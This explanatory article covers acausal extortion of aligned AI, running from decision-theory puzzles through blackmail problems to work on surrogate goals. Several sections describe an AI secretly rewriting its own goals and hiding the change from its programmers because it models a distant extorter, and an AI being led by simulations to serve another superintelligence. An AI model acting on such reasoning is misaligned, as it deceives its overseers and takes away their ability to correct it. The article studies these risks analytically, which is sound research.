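# Acausal extortion of aligned AI systems

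## What is acausal extortion, and which ideas does it rest on?

Acausal extortion is a threat that influences its target only through the target's own reasoning about the threatener, with no message or physical contact between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and from writing on how very capable artificial agents might deal with one another. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment, gives an example. An AI considers what other minds might exist elsewhere in the universe and models a paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of a powerful agent with a goal that nobody else shares. It concludes that this agent would do something very bad unless the AI rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. The AI then makes the change, although it has received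 no message and the paperclip maximizer may not exist.

The agent that makes such a threat is the extorter, and the agent from which it wants a concession is the target. An AI's principals are the people or institutions it acts for. An aligned AI, as used here, wants what its principals want, but it may bargain well or badly. Sharing its principals' goals would not protect the AI in Arbital's example and may be what makes it vulnerable, since an AI indifferent to the threatened harm would have no reason to concede.

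### Threats, offers and warnings

A threat here means a conditional plan to harm the target that would also leave the extorter worse off if carried out, and that the extorter adopts only to change what the target does. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Pressing the button only loses Alice money, so she can profit only if Bob gives in. If she has committed to pressing it whenever he refuses, and he pays with probability c, the threat changes her expected wealth by 1,000c − 500(1 − c) dollars, which is positive when c is above one third.

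But the same figures could also describe a trade. Compared with the worst outcome, Bob's payment leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off, as though she had sold him the service of not pressing the button. This description is absurd only because Bob had his $10,000 before Alice made her demand. Whether something is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline, the outcome from which we measure gains and losses. Baumann defines trade as a change that raises both parties above the "default", and extortion as a threat to push the other party below it unless they hand something over. He suggests that the default might be what an agent would do if it were simply maximizing its own utility, but concedes that the notion is vague.

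*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions why the default outcome should determine what a target does, since that outcome is no longer possible once the target faces a demand. The essay hypothesizes that people call something "blackmail" when they intuitively judge that they should refuse, and that no simple property of the decision problem underlies this judgment. If that is right, an instruction to refuse threats and accept trades is far from complete, because a programmer would still have to specify how to tell the two apart, which people do by intuition.

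In legal scholarship, *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) draws a more definite line between threats and warnings. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. If the act would have happened anyway, announcing it is only a warning, which gives both sides a chance to agree on something better.

Eviction for unpaid rent illustrates Elhauge's distinction between warnings and contrived threats, which depends on what the landlord would otherwise have done. Suppose the rent is $1,000 a month, an eviction costs the landlord $300, and another tenant is waiting to move in at the same rent. Evicting a tenant who has stopped paying brings the landlord $700 in the first month, while letting the tenant stay brings in nothing. The landlord would evict even if there were no way to announce it, so the announcement is a warning,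 and a tenant who ignores it on the principle of never yielding to threats loses the flat. If no other tenant is waiting, eviction costs $300 and brings in nothing, so a landlord who vows to evict anyway, purely to extract payment, is making a contrived threat. The tenant may owe the money in both cases. The distinction is also separate from credibility, because a landlord who makes a contrived threat may fully intend to carry it out.

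An agent could try to manipulate this baseline. One commenter on the LessWrong essay proposed a similar baseline, which is what the other player would do if it did not think its target responded to incentives. The commenter noticed that an extorter could alter itself to like doing the harm. It would then do the harm anyway, so its threat would pass for a warning. Elhauge's account suggests a reply. He counts a threat as contrived if the threatener took steps to make it credible and would not have taken them without the ability to communicate the threat. Where there is no communication, the condition could instead be that the agent would not have made itself this way if no target could reason about it. A target could check this in principle, but it would need to know the history of the extorter's preferences, and in the acausal case it has only its own model of an agent it has never interacted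 with.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Acausal extortion also requires that one agent's choice can matter to another agent that it cannot affect. Philosophers have argued about that possibility since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent can take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has gone by the time the agent chooses.

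Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects. A CDT agent reasons that box B is already full or empty and that nothing she does now can change that. If she believes it is full with probability p, taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

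Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she would be 99% confident that it was full, so her expected payoff would be $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, she would have a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, so her expected payoff would be $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B.

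Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An FDT agent arrives at the same two figures and also takes one box, but for a different reason. The predictor bases its forecast on a model of her reasoning, so when she imagines her reasoning leading to a different choice, she imagines the forecast changing too.

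The two theories disagree about the smoking lesion problem, which supposes that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In the standard formulation, an EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though some refined versions of EDT avoid this result. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and so doesn't depend on her choice, causally or otherwise.

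| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem with both boxes visibly full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes | smokes | takes both boxes |
| EDT | takes box B only | refrains | takes both boxes |
| FDT | takes box B only | smokes | takes box B only |

### Acts and policies

In the last column of the table, which is the hardest to accept, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave box A. Once the agent sees the million in box B, leaving the $1,000 in box A appears to be a pure loss, and CDT and EDT agents both take the $1,000.

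The result changes if one compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to each thing the agent might observe. If the predictor is again right 99% of the time, the policy "leave box A if box B is full, and otherwise take what there is" yields $1,000,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,000 in the other, or $990,010 on average. Always taking both boxes yields $11,000 on average. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its observations, even when another act looks better afterwards, so it leaves box A when it sees that box B is full.

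Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* gives a starker case, counterfactual mugging. God, whose predictions are always right, tosses a coin. On heads, he asks you for $5. On tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now costs you $5 and gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Someone designing an AI before the toss would therefore want it to pay. FDT is close to this way of judging policies by their value before the toss. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies outright, although they work with single acts for the problems in their paper.

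Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent who ends up poor because someone has penalized her good reasoning has not reasoned badly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not how she decides it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This dispute is unsettled, but whether acausal extortion is possible depends on how the agents involved actually choose, not on whether they are right to choose that way.

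Policy choice does not obviously favour either side of a threat. A target that chooses policies can refuse because refusers attract fewer threats, and FDT agents resist extortion for this reason in a problem called mechanical blackmail. But an extorter can choose policies too. If Alice reasons purely causally, she has no reason to spend $500 on ruining Bob once he has refused, and Baumann observes that targets might therefore ignore threats from such agents. An updateless Alice would still press the button if a policy of pressing had looked profitable beforehand.

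### Dependence without contact

Two agents who never communicate can still depend on each other's choices in several ways. The simplest is that they are copies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two CDT agents defect and leave with $1,000 each. Two FDT agents see that the same reasoning will settle both choices, so they cooperate.

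The other party need not be a copy of the agent if it can predict the agent accurately. Newcomb's predictor, for example, has a model of the agent that is accurate enough to give the same answer. Agents that can read each other's source code can even prove facts about how the other will act. Open-source game theory studies such agents. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* mentions one strategy from this field, which is to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other side has committed to this same strategy. Agents that never meet cannot inspect each other's code, so they would have to reason about what kinds of code are likely to exist, which is a much weaker basis for proof.

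Yudkowsky and Soares call the general relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would tell you nothing about the other. An FDT agent treats other agents' predictions of her as linked to her choices in the way the calculators' answers are linked, rather than as a coincidence like their colour. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a weakness in this account. A fixed procedure with a fixed input has only one possible output, so asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning from a logical impossibility, and there is no satisfactory account of how to do that. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about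 conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Still, the gap matters for acausal extortion, because every acausal threat requires the target to work out what an extorter would do if the target's own procedure had a different output.

Acausal trade is the friendly use of this kind of dependence. Slate Star Codex gives the example of two prisoners who cannot talk, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can propose a deal in thought, check in the simulation whether the other accepts, and then keep to it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, applies the idea to AI takeover. He proposes that humanity, if it succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence, should simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. When a simulated AI seizes power but leaves people alive and free, the simulators reward it with ten real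 planets. An AI that has really taken over cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation. If it spares the Earth, it gives up one planet if it is not in a simulation and gains ten if it is. An AI that values planets in proportion to their number therefore does better by sparing the Earth when the probability of being in a simulation exceeds one in eleven.

Matolcsi argues that this is not a threat, because AIs with most goals would be glad that the simulations exist, and an AI that refuses the deal can still retire to a server. If the simulators instead created AIs in order to torment those that disobeyed, the uncertainty about being simulated would work the same way, but the trade would become extortion because AIs that refused would end up below the baseline.

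In both cases, the influence works through the local agent's own thinking. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky attributes the immediate harm to the local AI's model of the distant agent, not to the distant agent itself. If the distant agent uses a decision theory like FDT, it may treat its choices as correlated with that model and choose its policy accordingly. A local AI that knows this will expect the distant agent to behave as though it could influence the AI's reasoning. Such an extorter has no way to influence an AI that never models distant agents.

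### How the idea developed

In the earliest proposals, humans made the threats. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that people could deter a rogue AI by promising that, if a friendly AI were built first, they would simulate the rogue AI and punish or reward the simulation according to how it treated them. Matolcsi knows of no earlier mention of using simulations this way against AI. However, Nelson's *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) cites a precedent, a 2004 paper in which the philosopher Adam Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred by a similar scheme. Nelson thought his plan was unlikely to work but worth trying given the stakes. He noted that it could fail if, for example, the AI had a built-in goal of not letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments, even where yielding would serve its other goals.

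In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko reversed the roles in the post now known as Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI extorts living people. In Yudkowsky's Arbital page, last updated in March 2016, the target is an AI. He credited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with noticing the security problem, and Nelson with a less general precursor.

Work on defences began at about the same time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. These are added goals meant to draw threats away from what an agent really values. Baumann coined the term and published the first post on them in 2017. Oesterheld later developed the idea formally as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original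 strategies. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, held a workshop on the subject in February 2026 and published DiGiovanni's research agenda that April. The agenda deals with conflict between AIs that can make credible commitments to one another, a much wider class of cases than threats without contact.

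## How could an AI with the right goals still be extorted?

The AI in Arbital's blackmail example may start from an innocent question, such as why humanity has seen no sign of alien life. Once it has modelled the paperclip maximizer, it finds that the maximizer's actions would depend on what the AI itself chooses. It then compares the threatened harm with the harm of secretly changing its own goals, and decides that giving in would be less bad.

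Suppose an AI shares its principals' values and rates a good future at 100, a universe full of paperclips at 0, and the threatened outcome at −9,900. If refusing leads to the threatened outcome with probability q, and otherwise to the good future, then refusing has an expected value of 100 − 10,000q. Conceding leads to the paperclip universe, which has a value of 0. So whenever q is above 1%, giving up the whole future is the better choice by the principals' own standards.

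Demanding that the AI change its goals also suits an extorter that cannot watch its target. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threats are less attractive if the target can pretend to comply and then sabotage the result. An AI that has really changed its goals no longer wants to do this. Demanding secrecy helps the extorter too, because programmers who noticed the change could reverse it. Secrecy also stops the AI from asking its principals whether to comply, since asking would count as refusing.

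### The conditions for a threat without contact

By Arbital's account, this scenario poses no danger to an AI that cannot model a dangerous mind, or that cannot consider logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT. A fuller breakdown has five conditions. A real extorter can profit from an AI it never contacts only if all of them hold:

1. The extorter exists, and the AI takes its existence seriously.
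2. The extorter has modelled this AI, or AIs enough like it, and acts on what the model shows.
3. The AI can infer what the extorter wants.
4. The extorter would carry out the threat if the AI refused.
5. The AI acts on reasoning of this kind.

An AI can also concede by mistake if it wrongly believes that an extorter has a good model of it and the resolve to punish it for refusing.

An AI could infer that an extorter might exist without being told. *Acausal trade*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, describes agents that estimate how likely it is that a suitable counterpart exists. A superintelligence might expect other superintelligences to exist because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so many kinds of agent would seek it.

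The extorter's model of the AI can be imperfect, but the extorter's behaviour has to depend on what the AI would actually do. If the extorter would harm those who concede as readily as those who refuse, conceding does not protect the AI. Even accurate prediction does not determine which side gives in. Baumann considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The extorter might foresee a refusal and drop the threat, but it is just as plausible that the extorter commits to the threat and the target, foreseeing this, concedes. He finds no obvious solution even in this special case.

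In Arbital's example, the AI can easily infer the demand only because it has already settled on a paperclip maximizer as the extorter. Other possible extorters would want other things. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, suggests that their demands would not be random, since agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. But these common intermediate goals, such as gathering resources, are of limited help in inferring a demand, because they concern what an agent can use itself, and a distant agent cannot use anything in the AI's part of the universe. Its demands there would depend on its final goals, which vary between agents.

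Whether the AI acts on the reasoning depends on its decision theory and on how far it trusts its own conclusions. A commenter on Arbital discussed a related danger, that a hostile mind might escape from the AI's simulation of it. The commenter argued that an AI with that much computing power would surely be thinking about how to think. The problem would then be whether the AI judged its own robustness correctly. A well-calibrated AI might notice that an argument for secretly deceiving its programmers is more likely to be flawed than sound.

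### Why shared goals do not protect the AI

An extorter needs to find something its target badly wants to avoid. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* describes a case in which developers align an AI with V, humanity's true value function, without making it immune to extortion. The most effective threat against this AI is the worst possible outcome according to V. Giving the AI an exact picture of what people dread makes that outcome useful to an extorter and so perhaps more likely. Arbital calls the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death a hyperexistential risk.

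An AI with simpler goals may give an extorter less to threaten. An AI that cared only about the number of paperclips could lose at most the paperclips it would otherwise have had, whereas an AI with human values could lose a good future and get one much worse than an empty universe. If the AI is also unsure what its principals value, an extorter can threaten anything the AI thinks they might care about. For example, the AI may give some weight to the view that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. It then cannot dismiss a threat of suffering by planning to create more happy people.

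Arbital suggests leaving this information out of early AIs. Developers would build an AI for limited tasks, would not try to teach it all of human values, and would label both death and fates worse than death as "bad". Commenters objected that an AI that learns what people want may also learn what they dread, because finding out whether someone values a thing means comparing it with the alternative. They also objected that an AI that ranks all terrible outcomes equally would be indifferent if it had to choose between extinction and something worse.

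The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about conflict between AIs in general. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its overseers want, but this is not enough to prevent conflict that the overseers would not endorse. The AI may be bad at cooperating, or may misunderstand its overseers' preferences about cooperation. Such a misunderstanding could explain Arbital's example. The AI might know exactly how terrible its overseers would find the threatened outcome, but not know that they would rather run the risk than have their AI deceive them.

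### Three different losses

The principals of an extorted AI can lose resources, the AI's loyalty, or whatever the extorter has threatened to harm. A defence against one of these losses can increase another. For instance, an AI that never gives in keeps its resources and stays loyal, but a real extorter might then carry out its threat.

An AI can concede resources without betraying its principals. If they understood the threat, they could authorize it to spend, say, a hundredth of its budget on paperclips. Governments have made comparable choices. Baumann notes that several paid ransoms for abducted citizens despite a G8 commitment not to.

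An AI that betrays its principals can harm them even if it gives the extorter few resources. If they discover that it deceived them for the sake of an agent it only imagined, they have reason to doubt everything else it does, and if they never discover the deception, they cannot correct it. This harm occurs whether or not the extorter exists, but only a real extorter can carry out a threat.

In Alice and Bob's case, a payment moves $1,000 from one person to the other, while pressing the button destroys $10,500, so carrying out the threat is the worst result for the two of them together. In the acausal case, the harm might fall on simulated people far away, whom neither the AI nor its principals would ever observe. How much this matters to the principals depends on how much they care about distant strangers.

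### When an ordinary threat pays

The incentives are easiest to see when the two parties are in contact. Let G be the extorter's gain from a concession, C the cost of carrying out the threat, and p the probability that the target concedes. An extorter that always punishes refusal has an expected payoff of pG − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p > C/(C + G). For Alice, G is $1,000 and C is $500, which gives the threshold of one third.

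Bob has to consider how likely it is that refusing will bring about the harm. Call this probability q. If paying makes him safe, he loses $1,000 by paying and an average of $10,000q by refusing, so he does better to pay when q is above 10%. If Alice might press the button even after he pays, what matters is how much refusing raises the chance that she does, and the threshold is still about ten percentage points. (It is slightly lower, because once Bob has paid he has only $9,000 left to lose.)

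The value of q depends mostly on the last move of the game. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a game in which the extorter makes a threat or leaves things as they are, the victim surrenders or resists, and the extorter then carries out the threat or drops it. If Alice makes a new decision at the last step, q is close to zero, but if she has already committed to pressing the button, q is close to one.

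Baumann's companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, describes the payoffs with three ratios. The first, r1, is the extorter's possible gain divided by its possible loss, which is 2 for Alice. The second, r2, is what the target loses by paying divided by the additional amount it would lose if the extorter carried out the threat. For Bob, this is $1,000 divided by $9,000, or one ninth. The third, t, is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the extorter, which is 20 here. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1.

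The two inequalities can be written in terms of the first two ratios. A threat is worth making when p > 1/(1 + r1), and conceding is better for the target when q > r2/(1 + r2). Baumann's cut-offs for r1 and r2 therefore require both thresholds to be below one half. The table applies the inequalities to variations on Alice and Bob's case, most of them from Baumann's two essays.

| Variation | Alice's threat pays if p is above | Bob does better to pay if q is above |
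|---|---|---|
| Original case | 33% | 10% |
| Alice demands $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 5% | 90% |
| The button costs Alice $5,000 | 83% | 10% |
| The button costs Alice all of her $10,000 | 91% | 10% |
| Bob is certain to retaliate | 71% | 9% |

Alice cannot improve both thresholds by changing her demand. Bob would readily pay $10, but a demand that small is worth making only if Alice is almost certain he will pay. A demand for $9,000 is worth making even if it succeeds only one time in twenty, but Bob has little reason to meet it. The extorter benefits from a cheap way to do great harm, which is why t matters.

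In the last row, Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is sure to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, so she needs to be much more confident that he will pay. But Bob now stands to lose $11,000, which makes him slightly more willing to pay if she threatens him anyway.

### What changes when there is no contact

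An ordinary extorter can send a message, which tells the target what to do and can also make the threat more credible. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats have some built-in implausibility, because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational. He listed four ways around this. A threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be, or actually be, irrational. The victim normally sees some sign of this, but an AI with no contact with the extorter would have to deduce that a distant agent had bound itself, which lowers q.

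Experimental work also suggests that messages matter. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) compared people's behaviour with and without one-way communication and asked participants about their beliefs. The results supported a model in which threats can create credible commitments through anger that depends on people's beliefs. A distant AI, however, may have nothing like anger to make its threats believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* names credible commitment and the disclosure of private information as remedies for some kinds of conflict, but agents that never communicate cannot show each other their commitments or their private information.

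The extorter, in turn, cannot be sure that its target has noticed the threat. Suppose only a fraction *a* of its potential targets have worked out what it wants. If it punishes every AI that does not comply, informed or not, it gains from the threat only when *a* × *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *G*), where *p* is now the share of informed AIs that concede. With Alice's payoffs and *a* at one half, more than two thirds of the informed AIs have to concede. With *a* below one third, the extorter loses even if all of them do.

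An extorter with accurate models of the AIs could punish only those that understood the threat and refused, but it would have to pay for the models. At $100 for each AI modelled, again with Alice's payoffs, the threat is profitable if half the AIs understand it and more than 47% of those concede. If only a tenth understand it, the extorter breaks even at best. Baumann leaves the cost of making threats out of his analysis for simplicity. He notes that a high cost would make extortion less attractive but might also lead extorters to make larger threats and demands.

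The extorter must also want something the AI can provide. In one of Baumann's variations, Bob has a PhD and no money, and Alice has a button that would annul the PhD and erase his memory of it. She cannot extort him because he has nothing she wants. A distant agent cannot collect anything from the AI, so it gains from extortion only if it cares what happens where the AI is. A paperclip maximizer meets this condition if it wants paperclips anywhere in the universe, but not if it wants them only in its own galaxy.

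Reputation affects both sides of an ordinary threat. Suppose that if Alice pressed the button, later targets would be more afraid of her and she would collect an extra $200. Her net cost of pressing it would fall to $300, and the threat would be profitable at any p above 23%. Suppose also that paying her would invite further demands that cost Bob $1,500. He would then be better off paying only if q were above 25%. Both effects disappear when nobody can observe what either side did, so the extorter needs a higher chance of success and the target has less reason to refuse.

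Prediction can have an effect similar to reputation. If several extorters have modelled the same AI, and its reasoning leads it to give in to one of them, the others will expect it to give in to them too. The extorter may face a similar risk. Baumann notes that an agent might refrain from extortion because it thinks that deciding to extort would make others more likely to extort it.

A distant extorter might also threaten many AIs at once, since AIs built by different civilizations could share some values. The extorter could lose little by doing this. *Credible commitments*, a text on threats and promises in international politics, points out that the maker of a threat loses something only if the threat fails. But Baumann sees a difficulty with threatening several agents who share a value. Each is tempted to refuse in the hope that the others will give in, and giving in is wasted if the extorter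 acts anyway because someone else refused.

The main difference is that the AI does not know whether an extorter exists. For Bob, q is just the chance that Alice presses the button, but for the AI it is roughly the product of four probabilities: that the extorter exists, that it has modelled the AI, that the AI has inferred its demand correctly, and that it would carry out the threat. If each is 60% given the ones before it, q is about 13%, and an AI with Bob's stakes does better to concede. If each is 50%, q is about 6%, and the AI does better to refuse. These figures are upper limits, because conceding to one possible extorter might provoke another with opposite demands.

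A larger threat can make up for a low probability. If each of the four probabilities is 1%, q is one in a hundred million. An AI that simply multiplies harms by probabilities would still concede if the threatened harm were more than a hundred million times as bad as conceding. But a larger harm usually takes more of the extorter's resources. Baumann points out that making a threat bigger leaves t unchanged and lowers r1.

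Combining the two inequalities shows how this limits the extorter. The target will concede at most q times the harm. If the extorter gains as much as the target gives up, its gain from a concession is at most q × t times its loss from carrying out the threat, so the threat can be worthwhile only if p > 1/(1 + qt). When q is one in a hundred million and t is 20, more than 99.99998% of targets would have to concede.

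This limit would not hold back an extorter that could do harm using very few resources. If t were ten billion, qt would be 100, and the threat would be worth making if about 1% of targets conceded. A distant superintelligence might be able to do harm this easily by simulating victims, and Yudkowsky describes simulating an early AI as taking extremely few resources. The extorter's gain could also be much larger than the target's loss if the two value resources differently. No one can measure any of these quantities for a distant agent.

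### Threats and doubts about being simulated

A distant superintelligence could also take control of an AI without threatening it, by changing what the AI believes about its surroundings. Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking". Suppose an AI tries to do what its programmers really want, and identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A superintelligence then runs a million copies of this AI. If the AI cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, and thinks it equally likely to be any of them, it will be almost certain that the superintelligence is behind the keystrokes. It may then serve the superintelligence while trying to obey its programmers. An extorted AI, by contrast, knows that it is acting for someone else and would prefer not to. Because this kind of attack involves no threat, a policy of refusing threats would not help against it.

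Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the attack to work. The AI must reason about what causes its sense data. It must expect distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in its region. And its goals must depend on beliefs about its environment that these superintelligences could exploit. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that an AI that keeps concluding it is in a simulation, and keeps being wrong, has failed to learn from experience. Yudkowsky answered that the belief might be correct. If the AI could see through a bluff, the superintelligence would have reason to actually run the copies, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail.

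Some extortion scenarios combine a threat with uncertainty about being a simulation. In *Is acausal extortion possible?*, an alien who controls a superintelligence simulates a person many times and threatens to torture the copies unless the person takes some action. The threat works because the person may be one of the copies. This matters for decision theory because a copy that refuses causes its own punishment in the ordinary way.

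Doubts of this kind can change even a CDT agent's decision. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its prediction by simulating the agent. If the agent is in the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If the agent is in reality, taking only that box costs it $1,000. An agent that thinks the two equally likely expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box, so CDT recommends doing so. With the same payoffs, CDT recommends taking one box whenever the agent's credence that it is in the simulation is above about 0.1%.

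The same reasoning applies to a threat. Suppose a CDT agent with Bob's stakes thinks it may be a copy that the extorter will punish for refusing. It does better to concede if it thinks the chance of being such a copy is above 10%. The original can't tell that it is the original, so it concedes too, even though the extorter could not have punished it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps have such doubts even when the predictor runs no simulation. Their reason is that anything the agent expects to act exactly as it does may count as a copy of it. If so, a CDT agent could be open to extortion by any sufficiently accurate predictor.

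Cooper and colleagues give conditions under which the policy that looked best in advance is among those that CDT permits for an agent that suspects it is a copy. All their methods require the other party's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's policy, so the results do not show that such an agent handles extortion well. An extorter might threaten only targets that are more than one third likely to pay, as Alice's payoffs would suggest, and then a tiny change in the target's policy could decide whether there is a threat. Cooper and colleagues show that in some cases with sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT consistently compatible with the best policy. A CDT agent that suspects it is a copy might therefore pay even where a policy of refusal would have prevented the threat.

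## Does a policy of never paying remove the reason to threaten?

The argument for a policy of never paying is that an extorter loses something when it threatens a target that refuses, so it has no reason to make a threat if it foresees a refusal. The argument is clearest in two blackmail problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. In both, the extorter can send the target a message.

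### Mechanical and counterfactual blackmail

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program to publish the information, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts her target perfectly and doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she foresees the target paying.

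Suppose the blackmail letter has arrived. A CDT agent pays because it reasons that the program is already running, so paying will cause a loss of $1,000 and refusing will cause a loss of $1,000,000. An EDT agent that has read the letter also pays, because it would much rather learn that it had paid than that it had refused. The blackmailer foresees that both agents will pay, and so blackmails them.

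An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure, given such a letter, produced a refusal. The blackmailer's forecast depends on that same procedure, so she would have foreseen the refusal and never started the program. A policy of refusing therefore loses nothing, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. Because the agent would refuse even after receiving the letter, a perfect predictor never sends it one.

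In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a problem they call counterfactual blackmail, in which the target is an AI that has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher obtains the AI's source code, which lets him predict it perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and the AI can stop it only by wiring him $100 million. The researcher is so risk-averse that he releases the virus only if he is sure the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because doing so saves it at least $50 million, so the researcher releases it. An EDT agent also pays at that point. If the AI would refuse to pay even after the release, the researcher predicts this and doesn't release the virus.

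EDT has a further weakness that can be exploited without a threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts what the AI would do if he asked it for $100 million. He sends the request only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An EDT agent pays, since paying would be proof that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the request 99.6% of the time and loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying would not prevent the scandal.

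### Why a CDT agent pays but would build one that refuses

A CDT agent judges an act by what it will cause, so whether it favours refusing depends on when it chooses. Before the researcher obtains the source code, writing a refusal into that code would cause him to predict a refusal and not release the virus. Building an AI that refuses is then worth $100 million. Once the virus is out, no choice can prevent its release, and the same rule favours paying. The agent's goals haven't changed, but it can influence fewer events. It would therefore pay for a way to bind itself in advance, and developers who reason causally would build an AI that reasons differently.

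Soares and Fallenstein propose building this foresight into the decision rule by making the agent updateless. An agent that follows a causal version of that rule refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail.

The causal version still fails in a variant Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. The researcher already has the AI's original source code, and the AI then gets a chance to modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent won't modify itself to refuse payment, because the researcher's forecast rests on the old code and nothing the AI does now can change it. If he has forecast payment, he will release the virus anyway, and an agent that pays loses $50 million less than one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the modification. The researcher can work all this out from the old code, so he releases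 the virus.

This could change if the agent thought it might be the researcher's simulation and cared about the real AI's money. Accepting the modification would then save $100 million if it was the simulation and lose at most $50 million if it was not, so it should accept if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is more than one in three.

A distant extorter is in much the same position as the researcher with the old code. It relies on what it can infer about the AIs that civilizations tend to build, so a later change in one AI doesn't affect its model. The change can deter the extorter only if it could have foreseen that this kind of AI would make it. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) thinks this problem hardly arises for people, and probably for almost any agent, because nobody has predicted them accurately enough before they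 committed. If that is also true of AIs and distant extorters, the threat is less of a concern, since an extorter could hardly base one on so poor a model.

The split between decision theories also changes when the agent cannot causally affect the extorter. In mechanical blackmail, a CDT agent pays because its money stops the program. Conceding to a distant extorter has no effect on the extorter, so a CDT agent refuses if it is sure it is not a copy.

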